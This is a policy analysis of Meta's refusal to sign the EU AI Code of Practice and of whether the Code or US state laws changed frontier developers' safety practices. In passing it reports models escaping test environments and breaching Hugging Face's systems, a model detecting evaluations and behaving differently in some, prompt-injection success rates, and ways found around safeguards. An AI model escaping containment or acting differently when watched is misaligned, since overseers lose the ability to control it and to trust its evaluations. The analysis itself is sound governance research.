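*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that by June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the US government examine its most capable models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed in May. These reviews were voluntary, and an executive order of 2 June invited developers to offer their models for up to 30 days. The headline of Hale (2026), *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, suggests that Meta was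 delaying but had not ruled the reviews out. Because Meta was slower than its competitors to cooperate with the Trump administration, loyalty to that administration is a poor explanation for its refusal to sign the Code.

If Meta expected weak enforcement, it had little reason to seek the AI Office's goodwill by signing. But it could also have signed and done the minimum, so it should have been roughly indifferent between signing and refusing. The possible fines are also large, since three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue is about $5 billion.

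**Bargaining with Brussels.** Meta had been campaigning against EU rules on AI long before the Code. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes a 2024 joint statement by Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, against Europe's "risk-averse, complex regulation". Kaplan's statement continued the campaign, opening with an attack on Europe's whole direction and siding with other businesses that had complained of over-reach. It came two weeks before the Act's duties began to apply, when a public refusal by one of the largest developers would put the most pressure on the Commission.

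The evidence favours this last explanation, bargaining, probably combined with a general reluctance to let governments examine Meta's models before release. That evidence is circumstantial, because a company with a sincere legal objection might have written the same statement. But bargaining explains why Meta rejected the whole Code so quickly and publicly, and why it did not sign only part of it, as xAI did.

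If that is right, Meta's refusal is weak evidence about how burdensome it is to test models or write a framework. It is somewhat better evidence that companies dislike having to give a regulator reports and access. The industry also fought hardest against these obligations during the drafting.

### Meta's safety practice since the refusal

Meta has since done much of what the safety chapter asks for, though with one large gap.

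Meta already had version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, dated 14 July 2025, four days before Kaplan's statement. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Meta replaced this document in April 2026, on the day it launched Muse Spark. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework with a new section on loss of control, and promised to publish Safety & Preparedness Reports on Meta's models. Meta presented the update as a response to more capable models and did not mention the Code.

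Meta improved at least one of its risk thresholds without signing the Code. In 2025, it based its thresholds on whether a model could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. In a July 2026 report on Muse Spark 1.1, it defined "high risk" as a capability that could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. At least for that threshold, a rival's release no longer obviously lowers the rating of a Meta model.

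Meta did not add harmful manipulation to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. As part of its cybersecurity assessment, Meta tested how well Muse Spark could trick people into helping a hacker, but that is a much narrower danger than changing the beliefs of large populations.

#### The Muse Spark report

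Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and at least as candid as many signatories' system cards. Meta tested a helpful-only version of the model and concluded that Muse Spark probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta then added filters and monitoring, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower", and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

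Meta also published results that made it look bad. In one test, attackers who hid malicious instructions in outside content succeeded 11.7 percent of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta said the weakness did not matter much at launch because the assistant could not yet use people's connected accounts, but it launched an agent five months later.

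Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model often remarked that it might be in a test. This was the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. Meta investigated and found signs that the awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. Another outside team found a few ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

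The move to closed weights gave Meta its own reason to invite testers. Meta's 2025 framework, as the Future of Life Institute notes, had relied on open release to let outsiders assess its models independently. Outsiders could not do that with Muse Spark because its weights were closed.

In two respects, Meta's process fits the Code badly. The key decisions about risk fell to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who also "oversee and conduct" the work of managing it. This is clearer than the unnamed "leadership team" of 2025, but the Code suggests that an executive who does not run research or products should monitor the risks. (Anthropic had a similar overlap when it signed.)

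Meta also gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of its users before the final assessment. It had done only a preliminary check, though the chemical and biological safeguards were switched on. If any of those users were in the EU, a signatory doing the same would have had trouble explaining why it had not finished its full risk assessment first.

The text shows faint signs of EU law's influence. Meta describes its security strategy as addressing "systemic risks of tampering and theft" and tracks its weights through to "post-market monitoring". Both phrases use terms from the AI Act, and the central inventory of weights resembles the register in the Code's appendix. The report is dated 28 April, 14 business days after the launch, and the Code lets a signatory deliver a full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The timing may well be a coincidence, and the wording is only slight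 evidence, but Meta has to comply with Article 55 somehow, and the Code is the obvious source of guidance.

#### Later models and incidents

By July 2026, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 reached "high risk" for cyberattacks as well as for weapons. Three months earlier, it had rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks. Meta published a model card when it launched Muse Wonder, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) links to the card.

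Meta has promised less than the signatories on incident reporting. When it tests future models with users before release, it will include "any relevant incidents" in its public report on the model. That promise doesn't specify how many days Meta has to report an incident or which authority it will notify. Article 55 still obliges Meta to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and California requires reports to its Office of Emergency Services, as METR explains. But Meta has not accepted the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so nobody knows how Meta would handle one.

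When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in November 2026, it accepted a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the country's data protection authority, the ICO, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The scheme covers personal data, not catastrophic risk, but it shows that Meta does not object to voluntary oversight on principle, at least when a regulator has raised its concerns before a launch.

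| | Meta in July 2025 | Meta in 2026 | Leading signatories in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks in public frameworks | Chemical and biological, cyber | Adds loss of control | All four of the Code's risks |
| Public report on a flagship | Model cards and research papers | Long safety report for Muse Spark; model card for Muse Wonder | System cards |
| Outside testing before release | Relied on open release for outside assessment | Apollo and an outside red team for Muse Spark | Several named groups, sometimes with only days of access |
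| Incident reports to the AI Office | No written policy | None publicly known | One confirmed, from OpenAI |
| Model Reports to the AI Office | Not required | Not required | Required, but confidential |

### Whether refusing brought closer scrutiny

EU officials warned in July 2025 that non-signatories might face greater regulatory scrutiny, according to BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The warning was partly a threat and partly a consequence of the system, since a company that doesn't sign has to make its own case that it complies.

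There is no public sign that the warning has come true for Meta. The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026 to some providers but not all, and whether Meta received one is not public. The Commission has publicly named only two developers as recipients of formal safety questions, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both signed the whole Code, and both attracted attention because their models escaped.

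Mätzler infers from the August requests that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If the Office holds to that, Meta gained little by refusing, because it will have to meet roughly the same standard and do more work to prove that it does. The Code would also then influence Meta's practice even though Meta did not sign it.

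### Why one company makes a weak control group

Meta chose not to sign the Code, whereas in a proper experiment regulators would assign the Code to some developers at random and compare them with the rest. A company that refuses may differ from the others in how much it cares about safety, how it deals with governments or how capable its models are, and any of these could explain a difference in their safety practices.

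Over the same period, Meta also spent fourteen months rebuilding its AI operation and stopped releasing the weights of its best models. Its new framework and long safety report may have resulted more from that overhaul than from any regulation. Differences specific to one company might average out if there were a dozen non-signatories to compare. DeepSeek and Alibaba are of little use as comparisons because they had no public frameworks to begin with and are subject to Chinese rules.

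Meta is also an imperfect control because it is exposed to the Code's influence. The AI Act binds it too, and its staff can read the Code. California's law requires every large developer to publish a framework, and METR notes that violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each. Comparing Meta with the signatories will understate the Code's effect if these pressures push Meta towards their practices, and overstate it if Meta is simply a more reluctant company. Much of what signatories do differently, such as sending Model Reports, is also confidential.

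The comparison is most useful for harmful manipulation, because California's law doesn't cover it and so cannot have pushed either side to add it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all signed the safety chapter and now cover manipulation in their frameworks. Meta rewrote its framework in the same period and added loss of control, which California's law also covers, but not manipulation. Meta might have addressed manipulation in a document that only the AI Office has seen, but OpenAI and Anthropic published their approaches to it.

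## Separating the Code's effect from other causes

California's frontier AI law may be the reason Meta added loss of control to its framework, and it could also explain much of what the signatories did. In the year after the EU duties began to apply, three American states enacted laws on the same subject, models became much more capable, and some broke out of their test environments. A developer that improved its practices that year could have been reacting to any of these.

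### The rival explanations

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the most serious alternative explanation because it has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 do not take effect until 1 January 2027, so they can explain earlier changes only if developers prepared in advance. Most developers probably had little to prepare. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises that developers already set up for the California and New York laws will not need significant new spending to comply with the Illinois law for more than a year.

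Rising capability, independent of the law, explains a lot of the change in safety practices. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this pushed even a White House opposed to AI regulation to consider reviewing models before release. The review it settled on was voluntary, but on 12 June the federal government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. No public action by the AI Office has restricted a model as directly.

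Government testing institutes are another possible cause of changes in developers' practices, particularly in external evaluation. In an August 2025 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said it had recently committed to working with CAISI, the American institute, on evaluating national security risks. OpenAI made that commitment at almost the same time as the EU duties began, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which led to more outside testing.

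The incidents of summer 2026 gave developers an obvious reason to improve containment. Customer demand is a weaker explanation for most changes. Businesses often ask for security certificates, but few would ask a developer to estimate the probability of a weapons attack.

The size of the fines suggests that EU law had more influence than California's, since California's maximum fine is much smaller than the EU's, which is 3 percent of turnover for a large developer. But California could impose its fines seven months before the AI Office could.

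### What the state laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

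The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, and on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | The Code | California | New York | Illinois | Who requires more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control | Same as California | Same as California | Only the Code covers manipulation |
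| Published framework | Summary, and only as necessary; full version goes to the AI Office | Whole framework, with redactions | Same, "in detail" | Same, from 2028 | The states |
| Report to a regulator | Full Model Report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration | Only the Code requires a full report per model; only the states require regular reports on internal use |
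| External evaluation or audit | Outside testing for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Only the Code requires outside testing; only Illinois requires an outside audit |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | New York and Illinois for most incidents, but the Code covers more of them |

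The Code is also broader on cyberattacks. The state laws cover attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a model step by step as it broke into a hospital's computers, the Code's definition of cyber offence would include the attack, but that part of the state definition would not.

The short deadlines in New York and Illinois apply to few incidents, because a "critical safety incident" nearly always requires death, injury or a catastrophe. If someone stole a copy of a model's weights and nobody was hurt as a result, the developer would probably have nothing to report under any of the three laws, but a signatory to the Code would have to report the theft within five days.

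California came close to requiring more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, describes a bill that counted theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt. It would have required developers to publish how much time and access they gave outside evaluators before a release, and the committee added yearly audits from 2030. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped the audits, counted several kinds of incident only if they caused harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. On outside evaluation, the final law requires only a summary of how far evaluators were involved.

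New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from its bill after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. The industry therefore won on this point in two American states but lost in Brussels, which suggests that the Code's rule on outside testing went beyond what everyone already accepted.

California requires developers to publish information, whereas the Code mostly requires them to send information to the AI Office in confidence. Public documents therefore understate the Code's effect relative to California's.

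### Whether the state laws drew on the Code

If California had copied the Code, the Code would deserve some credit for whatever SB 53 achieved. The evidence suggests that it did not.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. SB 53 was written to implement that report. By 8 July, two days before the Code came out, the bill required a published safety protocol, a public report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days. Encode AI (2025), a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, credited the expert group for the new provisions in a press release. Drafts of the Code had been public for months, so the bill's drafters could have read them, but the findings at the start of the final law cite the expert group and not the Code.

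New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, also before the final Code was published. It later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Latham & Watkins says Illinois then modelled its law on the other two.

In its August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered similar treatment to developers that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. But the three state laws that passed recognise only federal rules as a possible substitute for their own requirements.

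OpenAI's request suggests a further motive for signing the Code. Had California agreed, OpenAI's signature would have spared it a second set of rules.

The state laws and the Code are similar mainly because both draw on the developers' own frameworks. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice, and New York's repeated the finding almost word for word. SB 53 is therefore a separate cause from the Code, but it has the same weakness as an explanation because it also called for much that the leading developers were already doing.

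### Three tests of cause

If only EU rules require a practice, SB 53 cannot be the reason a developer adopted it, although incidents or new capabilities still could be. If SB 53 also requires the practice, the Code may have contributed, but the developer would probably have adopted it anyway.

The timing of a change in safety practices can help show whether the Code caused it. The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. xAI, for example, revised its framework shortly before each of the last two dates, and only the second revision clearly followed the Code.

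The easiest test to apply is to check which law the developer names, but it is also the easiest for a company to game. It shows only what shaped a document, which may differ from what shaped the company's conduct.

| Change | Do only EU rules require it? | When it appeared | What the developer names | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation in frameworks | Yes | September 2025 to July 2026 | xAI credits the Code; OpenAI names the Code and SB 53 | The Code |
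| Model Reports | Yes | Due from August 2025 | Reports are confidential | The Code |
| OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach | Yes | Summer 2026 | The Code and SB 53, in its framework | EU rules |
| Published compliance frameworks | No | December 2025 to June 2026 | Both laws, at OpenAI | SB 53 for publication, the Code for some of the content |
| More detailed security policies | Partly | September 2025 to May 2026 | Both laws, at OpenAI | Probably both |
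| Evaluators working inside companies | No | From March 2026 | No law | Public pressure |
| New safeguards for GPT-6 Astra | No | August and September 2026 | Its own Preparedness Framework | Incidents and rising capability |

#### A change that points to EU rules

OpenAI's report to the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach passes the first test. California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A sandbox escape comes closest to the fourth kind, but OpenAI could have argued that escaping is not deception, and Californian officials agreed that the breach fell below their threshold.

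Timing is less helpful here, because a company cannot report a breach before it happens. A comparison with Australia is more useful. OpenAI's month-long delay in reporting the breach there suggests that it understood its European reporting duties better, although the date of its Hugging Face report is not public.

On the third test, OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework as covering incident response under both California's law and the Code, so the announcement doesn't help distinguish their effects. But OpenAI also filed an incident report with the AI Office, which makes sense mainly as a response to EU rules. A company that simply wanted to be open could have published a blog post, which OpenAI did as well.

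The tests cannot separate the Code's effect from that of the underlying AI Act. Article 55 requires incident reports with or without a code. But only the Code clearly counts cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, so it probably had an effect beyond the Act's in this borderline case.

#### A change that does not

OpenAI introduced two new safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer. They are universal monitoring of the model's full activity, including its chains of thought, and a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

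OpenAI announced these measures within six weeks of the AI Office gaining its powers, so the Code may have prompted them. But two other events could also explain them. The announcements came within two months of the Hugging Face breach, and soon after OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

The other two tests count against the Code. It allows lighter checks during development, so it does not clearly require an alignment test before employees use a model. California's law comes slightly closer because it requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, but it does not require a particular test. When Lehane explains OpenAI's commitment to slow or stop development if necessary, he cites the company's own Preparedness Framework.

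OpenAI would almost certainly have added these safeguards without the Code. The AI Office's questions may have encouraged it, but its models had just broken into another firm, which was reason enough to monitor them more closely.

#### When two laws require the same thing

Removing the Code would change little about practices that both laws require, such as keeping a written framework, as long as SB 53 stays in force, which it may not. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge them in court, according to CSIS. If SB 53 fell and no federal law replaced it, the Code would be American developers' main reason to continue these practices. Some of the Code's value is therefore insurance against the loss of SB 53, which a comparison of practices before and after July 2025 cannot measure.

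### Evidence against any effect

Mistral is the closest available test of the Code's effect without California's SB 53. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, its Large 4 model would have needed about 340 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold in the American state laws, so those laws almost certainly do not cover it. The Code could well apply to it. Mistral has not published a new compliance framework, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all have.

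This is good evidence that SB 53, not the Code, led developers to publish frameworks. It is weaker evidence that the Code has no effect, because Mistral's duties under it may be very recent and any framework Mistral has may be confidential.

Two signatories also loosened voluntary commitments while the Code applied. Anthropic relaxed parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy six months after the EU duties began, and xAI later deleted its numerical limits. These changes would be surprising if the Code had made developers generally more cautious.

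The unredacted frameworks that both companies must give the AI Office may be stricter than the public versions, so neither case proves that the developer lowered its actual standards. But the AI Act's safety duties were already in force when Anthropic complained that governments were acting slowly, so the company evidently did not think the EU had solved the problem.

The Code may also have a side effect that reduces its net benefit. Once the law sets a minimum, a company can drop a stricter promise and still truthfully say that it meets every legal requirement. Nobody has shown that this happened at Anthropic or xAI, but it would be hard to detect because a company would have little reason to admit it.

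### OpenAI's call for binding American rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents and compulsory monitoring for misalignment. The rules would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable models.

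More than a year after OpenAI signed the Code, Lehane wrote in the post that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". This counts somewhat against the view that the Code has changed a great deal. He was arguing for American legislation and did not discuss the Code, so he may have had only the United States in mind. But the description roughly fits Europe too, where signatories choose their own risk tiers and decide how much risk to accept.

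OpenAI's call for binding national rules is only partly the reversal described in Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, and its August 2025 letter also asked for clear national standards. It did, however, change its mind about particular laws. Lehane counts SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company originally opposed it. Lehane attributes OpenAI's newer endorsements to the recent jump in capabilities.

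OpenAI had commercial reasons as well. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported in July that the industry's push for a friendly federal law was foundering, and that Lehane had turned to the states as a backup. A national law would also bind OpenAI's American competitors, and much of what OpenAI proposed resembles what it already has to do in Europe. Experience with the Code may have made such rules seem tolerable, which would be an effect of the Code on OpenAI's politics, but there is no direct evidence for this.

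One of Lehane's proposals goes further than the Code by requiring developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models breach during development or testing. The Code requires reports to the AI Office, not to the victims, and the AI Act may not apply to testing. The proposal closely matches what happened at Hugging Face, so that breach is a much likelier inspiration than EU law. If Congress adopted the proposal, US law would also give OpenAI a reason to disclose the next escape, and a report to Brussels would be weaker evidence that the Code works.
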